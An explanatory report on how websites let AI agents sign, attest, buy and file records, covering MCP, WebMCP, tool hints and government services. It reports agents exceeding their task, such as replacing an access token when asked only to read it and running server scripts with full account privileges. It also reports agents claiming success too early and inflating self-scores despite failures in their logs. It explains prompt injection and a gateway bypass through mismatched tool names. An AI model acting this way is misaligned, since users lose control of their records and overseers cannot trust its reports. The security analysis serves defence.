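# Websites that let AI agents sign, attest and submit records

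## What is a write action, and what changes when an AI agent performs it?

A write action is a request that changes something outside the program that sends it, such as filing a tax return, signing a lease, posting a review or paying a bill. Looking up a tax rate is not a write action, because it only reads information. For most of the web's history, people performed write actions themselves by filling in a form and pressing a button. AI agents can now do this for them. An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a person's goal by taking actions, often over many steps. Some websites have begun to publish actions meant for agents to call.

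In July 2026 Ajman, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates, renewed a trade licence through an agent system. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026) describes how the system works. It notifies a business owner before the licence expires and directs the owner to an assistant in the government's app. The assistant works out which steps the renewal needs, asks for approval and coordinates the departments. Some renewals require a valid commercial lease. If the lease needs renewing, the owner renews it first, with guidance, and the licence renewal then continues automatically.

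When an AI agent renews a lease and then a licence, much of its work is reading. Checking the expiry date and looking up the lease change nothing, and an agent that gets either wrong can check again. The two renewals are write actions because each alters an official record, and a mistake in the lease renewal can carry over into the licence renewal.

Ajman's government runs both the agent and the service. A user may also bring an agent to a website that somebody else runs. Governments are preparing for more agents of both kinds. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* sets out a plan for agents to fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments with public services as soon as 2027. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) gives a target for 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to use such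 agents by 2028.

A person who files a form decides to file it, submits it and sees the result. Using an agent separates these steps, which leaves room for error between them. The agent may write when the user asked it only to read. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, ran agents on 729 office tasks in three business systems and examined the requests the agents sent. When one task asked only for the value of a token that gives access to a news feed, three of the four language models tried to replace the token with a new one. Such errors were rare: agents that sent requests directly to the systems made unrequested changes in 9 of 465 tasks that asked only for information. The same agents created two records instead of one in 2 of 200 cases, a mistake people also make. The automatic check passed one of these cases because it looked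 only for a matching record. The tasks were short and each involved a single system, and Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more in harder settings.

The agent's account of the result may also be wrong. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *Task-State Governance* that agents frequently report success too early because they mistake their own message that the task is done for a change in the application. In their prototype, a separate program therefore checks new screenshots before it marks anything complete.

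### The people and credentials involved

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to renew a permit. The shopkeeper is the user, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The permit office is the site operator, which runs the website and decides which actions the site offers. The site may have an endpoint for renewals, meaning a web address that accepts requests from programs.

The office has to connect each request with an account. When the shopkeeper logs in, the site gives the browser an identifier, which the browser sends back with every later request. A login session is the period during which the site accepts that identifier. A program can instead use an access token, a credential that lets it use an account within stated limits, called scopes, such as permission to view applications but not to submit them. A key pair consists of two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private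 key secret and uses it to sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page or a customer review, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. According to security guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site for web developers, a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, so the model itself cannot guarantee that it will keep them apart. An agent in the browser can also work within the user's login session, according to the same guidance. The agent can then carry out a stranger's instruction with the user's permissions.

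### Two kinds of signature, two kinds of attestation

In cryptography, a digital signature is a value that a program computes from a private key and specific data. It shows that the holder of the key approved that data, and verification fails if anyone changes a single character. In law, a signature is an act by which a person or organisation adopts a document. An electronic signature is an electronic act that the law treats in that way. It may be a typed name or a click on "I agree", and it need not involve cryptography.

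An electronic signature and a digital signature can occur together or separately. They occur together when a signing service seals a contract with a key after the customer clicks. But an agent may also put a digital signature on every request it sends, thousands a day, so that websites can tell which key the requests came from. These signatures don't mean that anyone has agreed to a contract. Whether an agent's click counts as its user's electronic signature is a legal question that can't be settled mathematically.

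"Attestation" is similarly ambiguous. On a government form, it is a person's declaration, often under penalty, that something is true, such as that the income figures are complete or that the applicant lives at this address. In computer security, it is a statement that a machine produces and usually signs, such as that a particular version of a program is running on a particular device. A machine's attestation can be accurate even when the program submits a form full of false figures, because the attestation covers only the software.

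### Three ways to act on a site

An agent can use a web page much as a person would. It takes a screenshot or reads the page's underlying structure, picks the control that seems to match the request, clicks or types, and looks again. The website's operator doesn't have to prepare anything. But the agent can make an error at any step, and some errors have little to do with judgement. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that works by sight on live websites. Its score on a hidden set of tasks rose from 31 to 57 in less than a week, as its developers enabled it to find text on a page, search inside embedded frames, retry failed calls and take more steps.

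The agent can instead call the site's application programming interface (API), the set of endpoints that the operator provides for other programs. It sends a request with the fields filled in and receives a structured reply. One request can replace a dozen clicks if the agent knows or can find out what input the endpoint requires.

The agent can also call a tool that the site has described for agents. A tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format in which servers offer tools to AI applications. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft browser interface that lets an open web page do the same. An overview from Chrome for Developers (2026) gives the example of a `submit_application` tool, which helps the agent put what the user has said into the right fields. Chrome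 was still offering WebMCP as a trial when the overview was last updated in October.

Bechard and colleagues compared all three on the same tasks, with four models from early 2026. Their tool-calling agents used ready-made, publicly available MCP servers. The ranges below run from the weakest to the strongest of the four models.

| Way of acting | Success, all 729 tasks | Success, the 444 tasks of types open to all three | Average cost per task |
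|---|---|---|---|
| Working the page | 69–80% | 70–79% | $0.43–3.97 |
| Calling the API | 73–79% | 73–79% | $0.09–1.22 |
| Calling ready-made tools | 33–39% | 52–60% | $0.11–0.58 |

The tools performed poorly mostly because the catalogues were incomplete. One server offered 83 tools but had none for almost two thirds of the tasks on its platform, and many of its tools accepted only a few of the system's fields. When Bechard and colleagues gave the agent a single general tool that could send any request to the API, two of the models reached 74 and 79 per cent, at a lower cost than any other arrangement they tried with those models.

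Agents generally do better with tools written for the task than with ordinary web pages. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents on four simulated shops, each with both ordinary pages and an MCP server. Averaged over all tasks and models, agents took about a minute per task through MCP and nearly five through pages. When adding goods to a cart and checking out, GPT-5 reached the right end state in 93 per cent of tasks through MCP and 67 per cent through pages. The older GPT-4.1 did worse through MCP (73 per cent) than through pages (100 per cent), so success depends on the model as well as the interface. It also depends on who wrote the tool. In *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026), access to websites' own APIs raised the success rates of all five models tested by 12 to 20 percentage points on a standard set of web tasks. Tools that another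 language model had written by recording sequences of clicks helped mainly the weaker models and sometimes made the strongest one worse.

Averages like these make every method look more reliable than it is. An office that files the same form every week cares whether the agent gets every filing right. Bechard and colleagues tested ten variants of each task on one platform. Claude Opus 4.6, calling the API, succeeded in 79 per cent of single attempts but completed all ten variants for only 41 per cent of task types. Using the web page instead, it managed 48 per cent.

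The methods rank differently on control than on reliability. An agent that operates the page in a user's login session can do nearly anything the user can. Bechard and colleagues left these agents out of their audit of unwanted changes because a click that submits a form looks the same in the logs as a click that opens a menu. The user can watch the agent work, though, and the agent still encounters the operator's warnings and confirmation screens. With an API, control depends mainly on the credential. A read-only token prevents a filing whatever the agent tries, while a broad one permits any request the agent can compose.

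Tools let the operator choose each action and each input, and leave the last step to a person. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP* shows a web form that the browser fills in on the agent's behalf, leaving the final click to the person. But a short list of tools can also block legitimate work. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the most restrictive of three interfaces supported 23 of 50 legitimate workflows, while the most open one supported 46. A short list doesn't always restrain the agent, either. One of Bechard and colleagues' agents was asked to order an iPad, found no tool for ordering, and opened a support ticket instead. On 12 other tasks, the agent used an available tool to create a script, which then ran on the server with the full privileges of the account.

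Agents may also ignore the tools. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that agents with MCP tools attached used only those tools in 6 of 21 runs. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) found that an agent called a tool on fewer than one task in five, although about three quarters of the tasks had a suitable one. If an operator puts a safeguard only in the tool, it therefore won't apply when an agent takes another route. The Agentic AI Foundation advises running the same server checks on a tool call as on a change made through the website.

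### How consequential is the action?

Posting a comment and swearing a declaration are both write actions, but they call for different levels of care. Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the action can be undone, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it states a fact or commits the user to a duty.

Some actions can be undone more fully than others. Yang, Pu and colleagues' prototype marks actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Restoring an edited field is reversible. A refund is compensation, because the money comes back but the sale and the refund both happened. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), which classifies the effects of actions in mobile apps, adds that a reversed action can leave residue, such as a notification or a confirmation email that somebody has already read. It has a separate category for effects on other users, which is the second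 question here. For example, deleting a message does not remove what its recipients learned from reading it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) grades twelve classes of action for AI agents in finance, chiefly by reversibility. Drafting for a person is fully reversible, contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a payment is irreversible. Attesting is in the same class as filing to a regulator, and this is the only class the paper marks as having legal effect. The third question covers legal effect separately because reversibility does not capture it. For example, a site may let a user correct a false declaration for weeks afterwards, but the declaration was still false when the user made it.

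| Action | Can it be undone? | Does it affect third parties? | Does it state a fact or undertake a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Yes, by deleting it | No, while it stays private | Neither yet |
| Public comment | Partly; copies and notifications remain | Yes, readers and anyone it discusses | Often a fact, seldom a duty |
| Purchase | Often, by cancellation or refund | Yes, the seller | A duty to pay |
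| Signature on a contract | Usually only if the other side agrees or the law allows it | Yes, the other party | Usually a duty |
| Sworn declaration | A correction can follow, but the original was still made | Yes, whoever relies on it | A fact, under penalty |

How serious a write action is depends on the case. A comment that accuses a named business of fraud is more serious than a cheap purchase with free returns. A draft is harmless only while something keeps it from being submitted. Hsu and colleagues rate an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval as riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read, though they add that access to sensitive data can make reading risky too. They also warn that several agents can together perform an action that none could perform alone, as when one retrieves the data, another prepares the transaction and a third submits it.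 Chrome for Developers advises people who build agents to assume that a tool changes something unless the site has clearly marked it as read-only.

A sworn declaration can be false even when every figure on it is right, a problem the other four mostly do not raise. Many declarations include a statement that the signer has read the form and believes it to be true. An agent can copy an income figure from a payslip more accurately than its user would, but if the user never looked at the form, that statement is false.

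## Which websites let agents sign, attest or submit records?

AI agents can sign, attest or submit records through electronic-signature services, online shops and a few small sites that collect pledges or posts from agents. Governments have mostly just published plans to allow this. Usually the agent prepares or sends something and a person takes the last step. Websites accepted signatures from other programs well before AI agents existed.

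### The White House petition site

We the People was the White House's petition website under President Obama. In 2014, when the site had more than 16 million users, the White House opened a "write" version of its API, which let other websites collect signatures and submit them. Once the White House had validated these signatures, they counted toward the 100,000 a petition needed to receive an official response, as Heyman explained in *The New We the People Write API*.

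The White House's *For Developers* page required developers to request a key that identified them and send it with each signature. Their sites also had to display a notice, before anyone signed, that the White House had not endorsed the site. The White House then had a contractor email the signer to verify the signature. The email was a weak test of whether the signer was real, because a reply proves only that somebody can read the mailbox. An agent with access to its user's email could pass it.

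Developers could practise on a test site where signatures didn't count. On the real site, the White House could remove signatures, and could block any key or network address that it reasonably believed was creating them automatically or in bulk. Other programs could add a name to an existing petition, but the White House's terms of participation allowed only individuals working directly on its own website to create one.

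### Electronic-signature services

An electronic-signature service sends a document to its signers and records when each one signs. An agent can do most of the work of getting a document signed without signing anything itself.

SignatureAPI runs an MCP server that lets an agent send "envelopes" (documents with a list of signers), manage the signing and check who has signed. The account holder only has to log in once. One suggested use is to send a non-disclosure agreement to several people with a single prompt. According to SignatureAPI's *AI Agents* page, the agent works in test mode by default and a person approves each live send. The recipients sign the documents themselves. If the agent picks the wrong draft, a recipient may still sign it before anyone notices.

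Smallpdf's *The eSignature API built for AI agents* (2026) describes a competing product that gives the agent its own account, with a separate key, permissions and log. A company can therefore tell the agent's actions from its employees' and revoke the agent's access without affecting theirs. It can also have a person review high-stakes documents before they go out. Smallpdf advertises that agents can "send, track, and close signatures autonomously", but the functions it lists are sending requests, tracking them and issuing reminders, not signing on someone's behalf. It charges by the request. Smallpdf also advertises almost 37 million documents signed in 2025, but that figure covers all its customers, with no separate count for agents.

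### Pledges, posts and registries

Some much smaller sites invite agents to sign in their own names. *The Pledge Wall* is a public list of organisations and agents that have joined a "Symbiont Machine Consciousness Pledge". To sign, an agent submits a website's domain name, an agent name and a justification of 20 to 500 characters. The entry appears within seconds and requires no human action.

The documented example includes a contact address but no password, key or other credential. If the server works as documented, an entry shows that somebody sent a request, but not that the domain's owner knew about it. The site describes its entries as permanent, which would make a false one hard to correct. Signatories can instead propose a change to a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, which at least requires a GitHub account.

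Before an agent can post on The Commons, a discussion site for AI systems, a person has to create an account, set up an identity for the AI and generate an access token. The agent then posts by sending the token, the identifier of a discussion and up to 50,000 characters of text. Nobody approves individual posts, but the site limits how many an agent can make per hour and logs each action, and the token can be cancelled at any time. The Commons' *API Reference* warns that the server returns the web's standard success code even when a post fails, and puts the error in the body of the reply. An agent that checks only the code will therefore report failed posts as successful.

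Article 11 AI, another small project, wants a human involved in every binding step. Its *Agent Protocol* has six stages. The agent reads a file and tells its operator that the project is open to contact. The operator must then contact the project, where people decide whether to approve the request and issue a credential. Only then may the agent send requests by itself. The protocol also forbids agents from submitting forms on their own. All three of its endpoints are still marked as planned, so the protocol is currently a policy without a working service.

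A site operator could use a registry of agents to look up who answers for a particular agent. The Pledge Wall's GitHub file is a registry only in that it lists names. Larger registries list tools rather than agents. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a registry of 24,135 MCP servers, drew 400 at random from those that run on a user's own computer, and tried to start them. Only 195 ran. A listing is therefore poor evidence that a tool works, let alone that anyone uses it.

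### Shops

Online shops let agents go furthest. In August 2026, Shopify, which hosts online shops for merchants, put ten WebMCP tools on every storefront built with Liquid, its template language. The tools Shopify listed at the time let an agent search the catalogue, fill a cart and take the shopper to the checkout, but not place the order. By late November, Shopify's *Web MCP tools* also listed a tool that places the order after the buyer confirms it. This tool works only on eligible checkout pages, and on the rest the buyer finishes by hand.

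The cart tool keeps an agent from silently deleting something a shopper has just added when both are shopping in the same tab. The agent sends a complete list of items and quantities, which replaces whatever is in the cart. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool leaves the cart alone and returns its current contents.

Agents that don't work in the buyer's browser can call Shopify's servers. Any agent can fill a cart without identifying itself, but according to Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents*, the checkout requires authentication or a signed request. The requests follow the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared format for purchases by agents. In an example from the protocol's documentation, the agent opens a checkout by sending the buyer's name and email address, the items, and a link to the agent's own profile. It can later submit the payment,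 though Shopify sends some buyers to the merchant's page to finish. When an agent uses Shop, Shopify's shopping service, buyers with a Shop account confirm the total and choose a payment method, and the agent does the rest. Buyers without an account pay on the merchant's page, according to Shopify.

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page describes another format with much the same scope. It lets agents create, change and complete a checkout and pass on a payment token.

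The company that makes an agent also limits what it can buy. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT can use a website's tools within the user's signed-in session but asks for confirmation before it makes a purchase, sends a message or deletes data. Instructions from the website can't replace that confirmation. OpenAI says its cloud browser, which runs on the company's own computers, doesn't sign in to websites or complete payments, and the task stops if a site requires either. The same shop could therefore take an order through the desktop app but not through the cloud browser.

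### Government services

The best evidence on public services comes from *RADAR* (2026), by Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda of the World Bank. It compared 166 countries on whether a chatbot could explain a public service and whether an outside agent could reach it.

In a test of explanations, four language models answered questions about 20 services, such as renewing an identity card or filing taxes, in short English conversations. Two of the models then scored the answers, mainly on whether they were specific and cited official sources. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, which would have meant verifying the rules for 20 services in every country.

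Jordan and colleagues tested access by asking agents to get as far as they could towards obtaining a birth certificate. The agents stopped where the site required a login or another personal credential. Four models worked from the page's code and three from screenshots. Each agent scored its own attempt out of 10, and another model audited the scores against the logs. In pilot runs, agents had given themselves 9 or 10 even when their logs recorded serious failures, so the researchers changed the instructions to require evidence for each score.

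In every country, the models scored higher for explaining services than their average for access, with a mean gap of 2.37 points. The two scores measure different things, so the direction of the gap means more than its size. In Saudi Arabia, the models scored 8.73 for explaining services and 3.61 for reaching them. Estonia had the highest overall score, 8.18, and North Korea the lowest, 3.04. A country's standing on the United Nations index of digital government accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in explanations but only about a quarter of the variation in access, so a government that does well in the usual rankings can still be hard for an agent to use.

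The United Arab Emirates ranked 123rd, with one of the widest gaps. This is consistent with Ajman's automated licence renewals, because Ajman's government runs the agent that handles them, whereas this study used outside agents. The study's agents also all connected from one region of the United States, and some portals may treat foreign visitors differently.

A low score isn't always a fault because, as Jordan and colleagues point out, a barrier around payments or identity checks may be working as intended. They recommend that governments let any agent read eligibility rules, fees, opening hours and procedures, but generally require authentication, consent and authorisation for personal decisions, applications, payments and acts with legal consequences.

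The study did not measure which services already make this division, and its agents never went past the login. Its two examples of official MCP servers are both on the open side, and neither accepts filings. The US Government Publishing Office offers one for searching federal documents, and India has one for official statistics, whose coverage has grown from 7 statistical products to 21. Interfaces built for machines are rare, with 84 per cent of results at zero on the part of the test that looked for them.

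Ukraine is trying to go further with Diia.AI, a platform meant to deliver a public service in response to a single request. For agents that residents bring themselves, Jordan and colleagues propose registries of certified agents and a digital power of attorney, which would formally authorize an agent to act for someone.

### Who has adopted WebMCP, and how much do agents use it?

Three companies brought WebMCP, which is still a draft, into their products in August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Shopify added WebMCP tools to its storefronts, and the next day the network company Cloudflare released a preview that adds them to its customers' sites. On 25 August, OpenAI let ChatGPT's desktop browser use such tools. For the first time, a widely available agent could call WebMCP tools across a whole shopping platform.

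A site's operator can turn on Cloudflare's preview with a switch, without changing the site's code. Rowe explains in *Give any website a WebMCP interface* that the preview comes with two sets of tools. One reads information about the origin of images, and the other offers the visitor's agent the tools on the site's existing MCP server. Turning on the preview therefore adds a write action only if that server already has one.

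None of this shows how often agents use the tools. When Search Engine Journal reviewed the companies' material in late August, neither OpenAI nor Shopify had given figures for tool calls, completed tasks or purchases.

Cloudflare does publish regular scans of the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out those where agents would have nothing to do. In April 2026 fewer than 15 sites had either a catalogue of their APIs or a server card, a file that describes an MCP server, as Jesus and Morrison reported in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*. By late May there were more. Nnorukam (2026), in *A Developer's Guide to WebMCP*, gives Cloudflare's figures for the 111,076 domains scanned in one week that month:

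| What the scan looked for | Share of domains | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol | 4.4% | 4,888 |
| API catalogue | 0.15% | 167 |
| MCP server card | 0.11% | 122 |
| A2A agent card, which describes an agent | 0.0081% | 9 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | 0.0036% | 4 |
| WebMCP | 0% | 0 |

The commerce protocol at the top may lead because platforms switch it on for every merchant. Shopify's storefronts, for example, publish a profile in that format. The zero for WebMCP is out of date because the scan came before Shopify's launch, and the count may have been too low even then. Nnorukam describes searching for a header that servers send with a page, but a page can register WebMCP tools with a script that runs after it loads. A community directory, webmcp.cool (2026), listed 75 sites with WebMCP in early June, though many of those could also have been too small for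 the scan. Even an accurate scan would measure only what sites offer. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* describes its chart as measuring adoption across domains, and the chart does not count calls.

Nnorukam put three read-only tools on his personal site in February 2026 and counted no calls from outside agents in 93 days. This is weak evidence about demand, because no browser in general release could fully run his code at the time.

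More data exists on MCP as a whole, though most of it concerns tools unrelated to signing or filing. It is hard to tell from labels how many MCP tools make changes, because many tools lack them. In Afsar's sample, 58.8 per cent had none of the optional safety annotations, which include the read-only mark.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools by what they do. Tools that act on something outside the agent rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. These figures count downloads of the software that provides the tools, and don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. The category is broad enough to include editing a file, and much of the growth came from general tools for operating a computer or browser, which can submit a tax form or just scroll down a page. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of the downloads.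 Stein also found fast growth in one kind of consequential action, financial transactions, and tracked those tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

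## How does an agent find and call a write action?

An agent gets a list of tools from a server or an open web page, picks one by its description, and sends a call with the inputs filled in. With MCP, the tool's code runs on a server, and each call usually includes an access token. With WebMCP, the code runs in a page in the user's browser and uses their login session. The permit office could offer its renewal through either one.

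### Describing and listing a tool

An MCP description of the renewal might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "renew_permit",
  "description": "Files a renewal of a trading permit and charges the fee.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "permit_number": { "type": "string" },
      "years": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 3 },
      "idempotency_key": { "type": "string" }
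    },
    "required": ["permit_number", "years", "idempotency_key"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": true
  }
}
```

The model reads the name and description to decide whether the tool fits the task, and the schema to see what to send. The server must check the inputs it receives. It can use the schema to reject a seven-year renewal when the maximum is three years, but not to detect that the agent has sent the permit number for the wrong shop. The idempotency key identifies this particular renewal, so the server can recognize a retry if a reply gets lost. The annotations are hints about how the tool behaves.

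The client (the part of an AI application that talks to MCP servers) gets the description by sending a `tools/list` request. It first needs the server's address, which may come from the user, an employer or a registry. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to depend on the caller's credential but not on earlier requests over the same connection. The office can therefore show `renew_permit` only to callers whose tokens allow filing. It must still refuse calls to that tool from anyone else, because a client can call a tool without requesting the list.

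The reply also includes a time limit for reusing the list. If the office adds a required input before the limit expires, calls based on the old list will fail. Clients can subscribe to change notifications to detect updates sooner.

### Calling the tool

This request renews the permit for one year. The values are invented, but the format follows *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers calls over the web.

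```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: renew_permit

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "renew_permit",
    "arguments": {
      "permit_number": "TR-20418",
      "years": 1,
      "idempotency_key": "renewal-5f0c91"
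    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleAgent", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are headers, and the rest is the body. The `_meta` part gives the protocol version, the client's name and what the client can do. "Elicitation" means the client can ask the user a question. The client supplies its own name, so the server relies on the token to decide what the caller may do.

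The request repeats the tool's name from the body in its headers so that a gateway, a machine that screens or directs traffic, can read it without opening the body. The server must reject the request if the two names differ. Otherwise a caller could name a harmless tool in the header, get past the gateway, and have the server run a different tool named in the body.

The request contains everything the server needs. In the previous version of MCP, the client and server began with an introductory exchange, and the server could then issue a session identifier for the client to send with each later request. The client had to keep using the same machine unless the operator's machines shared their session records. The July version removed both the exchange and the session, so any of the office's machines can handle any call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The four main development kits supported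 the new version on the day of its release, and Anthropic began adding it to its Claude products, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Some servers still use the old format, and a client can fall back to it.

If the renewal succeeds, the server returns a result marked `complete`, which might contain a receipt number. If the request is faulty, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool runs but fails, perhaps because the permit has already lapsed, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, so the model can read what went wrong and correct its inputs. A client that checks only whether a result came back can therefore mistake a failed renewal for a successful one.

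When a filing takes hours or days, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server immediately return an identifier that the client can use to check progress later.

### Passing an identifier from call to call

A renewal may take separate calls to start a draft, attach the lease and submit. Because MCP no longer has sessions, the server returns an identifier, such as `draft_id`, from the first call, and the agent includes it as an ordinary input in later calls. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, shows the same pattern in a shop, where a `basket_id` links the calls that create a checkout, add an address and confirm the order.

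MCP's maintainers prefer explicit identifiers to hidden session data because the model can read an identifier and use it with several tools. But the model can also mix up identifiers. An agent renewing permits for two shops could submit the wrong draft, and the schema wouldn't catch the error because both identifiers have the right form.

The Model Context Protocol guidance describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability". Knowing the identifier shouldn't be enough to open the draft, so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that draft. This check stops a stranger, but not an agent that mixes up two shops that have the same owner. If the server doesn't require a login, anyone who has the identifier can use the draft, so the identifier should be hard to guess and expire after a limited time.

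### When the server needs an answer first

Suppose the fee has gone up and the office wants the user to accept the new amount. Before filing anything, the server replies with an `InputRequiredResult`, whose type is `input_required`. The result contains a message for the user and a schema for the answer. It may also contain `requestState`, a string that holds whatever the server needs to resume.

The client asks the user, then resends the whole original call under a new request number, with the answer attached and the string unchanged. If the answer is acceptable, the server files the renewal and replies with `complete`. Supabase, a database company, expects to use such questions to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement.

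The server doesn't have to store the first call, because the second contains everything it needs. But the string passes through the client, which could alter it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server must treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects what the server allows, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any version that fails the check. The server should also include the caller's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call in the string, so that nobody can use the answer about a one-year renewal to file a three-year one.

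A client can send the same approved call twice before the string expires, and both copies will pass these checks. To count each answer only once, a server has to keep its own record of used answers.

A server may ask the user a question only if the client has declared support for such questions, and the client may never return an answer. An office that requires an answer therefore has to turn some agents away. The answer also reaches the office through the client, so the office can't be sure a person gave it.

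Developers who worked from the release candidate, the near-final version that MCP's maintainers published in May, may need to update their code. The flow is the same, but the example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the candidate uses `inputRequired`, which is `input_required` in the final text. The example also describes the question with a type and a schema, while the final version uses a method called `elicitation/create` with its own parameters. A client built to the final specification may not recognise the older form.

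### Offering the tool from a web page

With WebMCP, the permit office can add the tool to the page where people already renew their permits, so it doesn't need an MCP server. The simpler method is to add the attributes `toolname` and `tooldescription` to the existing HTML form. An example from InfoQ (2026) also includes `toolautosubmit`, which lets the agent submit the form as well as fill it in. For anything more complicated, the page's script calls `document.modelContext.registerTool()` and supplies a name, a description, a schema and the function to run.

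The user opens the renewal page and logs in, and the page registers a tool called `renew_permit`. The browser translates the tool's description into MCP's format and passes it to the agent (Brosset, 2026). When the agent calls the tool, the browser runs the function inside the page. The function can send the same request as the page's own button, and the user can watch the page change. The agent then receives whatever the function returns.

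Because the request comes from a page where the user is already logged in, the agent doesn't need its own token. This saves work, but it also means no scopes restrict the tool, so it can do anything the session allows unless the office adds its own limits. The tool is available only while the page is open, so an agent running overnight on a remote server can't use it.

Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends keeping a WebMCP tool's description to 500 characters and each input's to 150, because longer texts may exceed limits that agents impose. A sworn declaration with its penalty clause can easily be longer than that, so the office would have to show the wording on the page for the user to read.

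The page can limit which other sites reach its tools. Browsers group web content by origin, roughly the site's address, such as `https://permits.example`. By default, agents can use a registered tool, but other origins can't see or call it, even when one site embeds the other in a frame. The office can open the tool to particular origins, such as a chamber of commerce that embeds the renewal form, by listing them in an option called `exposedTo`. Chrome for Developers advises caution even with read-only tools, because they can reveal information about the user.

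This limit doesn't protect against code inside the page. If the office loads a script from an advertising or analytics company directly into its page, that script runs with the office's origin. The group's April agenda included how to protect tools from such scripts, according to minutes published by the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body (W3C (2026)).

| | MCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
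| Where the tool's code runs | On a server | In an open web page |
| How the agent finds tools | It asks a server whose address it has | It opens a page that registers them |
| Whose access a call uses | That of the token sent with the call | That of the user's login session |
| How a tool asks for more | It returns `input_required`, and the client repeats the call | It can call `requestUserInteraction()` while running |
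| Works with no page open | Yes | No |
| Standing | Released specification | Draft, with browser trials |

### Hints don't enforce anything

Both protocols let a site attach hints to a tool. In WebMCP, `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing. `untrustedContentHint` marks one whose output may include text from strangers, such as customer reviews, which the agent should treat with suspicion. `consequentialHint` marks an action that is high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as transferring money. Chrome's June guidance listed only the first two hints, and the September version added `consequentialHint`.

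The agent or browser decides how to act on a hint. If the office sets `consequentialHint` on `renew_permit`, the browser can ask the user to confirm, but the call files the renewal even if the browser doesn't ask. If the office marks the tool as read-only by mistake, the call still files the renewal, and the browser may skip the confirmation that would have alerted the user.

MCP has had hints since 2025, and its developers debated from the start how useful they were. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The developers decided to call all such information hints and to require clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The maintainers explained in a March post (Model Context Protocol (2026)) that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They recommend network controls or an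 isolated environment when a guarantee is needed. For the permit office, the equivalent is a check on its own server that refuses a filing without the right permission or approval.

Clients should assume that a tool without hints makes changes, may destroy data and isn't safe to repeat. According to the March post, clients vary in how strictly they do this, and most trust any server the user has installed.

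MCP's hints also fit official filings poorly. `destructiveHint` separates changes that destroy something from changes that add something. A permit renewal adds a record, so the description above correctly sets the hint to false, and the same would be correct for a sworn declaration. A client that warns only about destructive tools would therefore give no warning before an act with legal effect. WebMCP's `consequentialHint` comes closer to what the office needs to convey.

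### WebMCP is still a draft

WebMCP is a Draft Community Group Report edited by engineers from Google and Microsoft. It is not a W3C standard, nor is it on the W3C's standards track. When MCP Playground described it, the text was dated 26 August 2026 and the project had more than 100 open issues.

An early version of the draft put the interface at `window.agent`. By February this year it had moved to `navigator.modelContext`, and later Web Machine Learning Community Group drafts moved it to `document.modelContext`. A page may have to check for both newer names for its tools to work in more than one browser version. Di Maio pointed out on a W3C mailing list that the February draft's security and accessibility sections were empty.

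Chrome offered an early preview of WebMCP in February, which developers had to switch on. A member of the Chrome team called it "an early prototype for developer testing" in Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing* (2026). In May, Google announced an origin trial, which lets sites that register with Chrome use the feature with ordinary visitors. The trial covers Chrome versions 149 to 156, according to Lumar, a company that checks websites. Microsoft's Edge has included WebMCP since version 147, but it has to be switched on.

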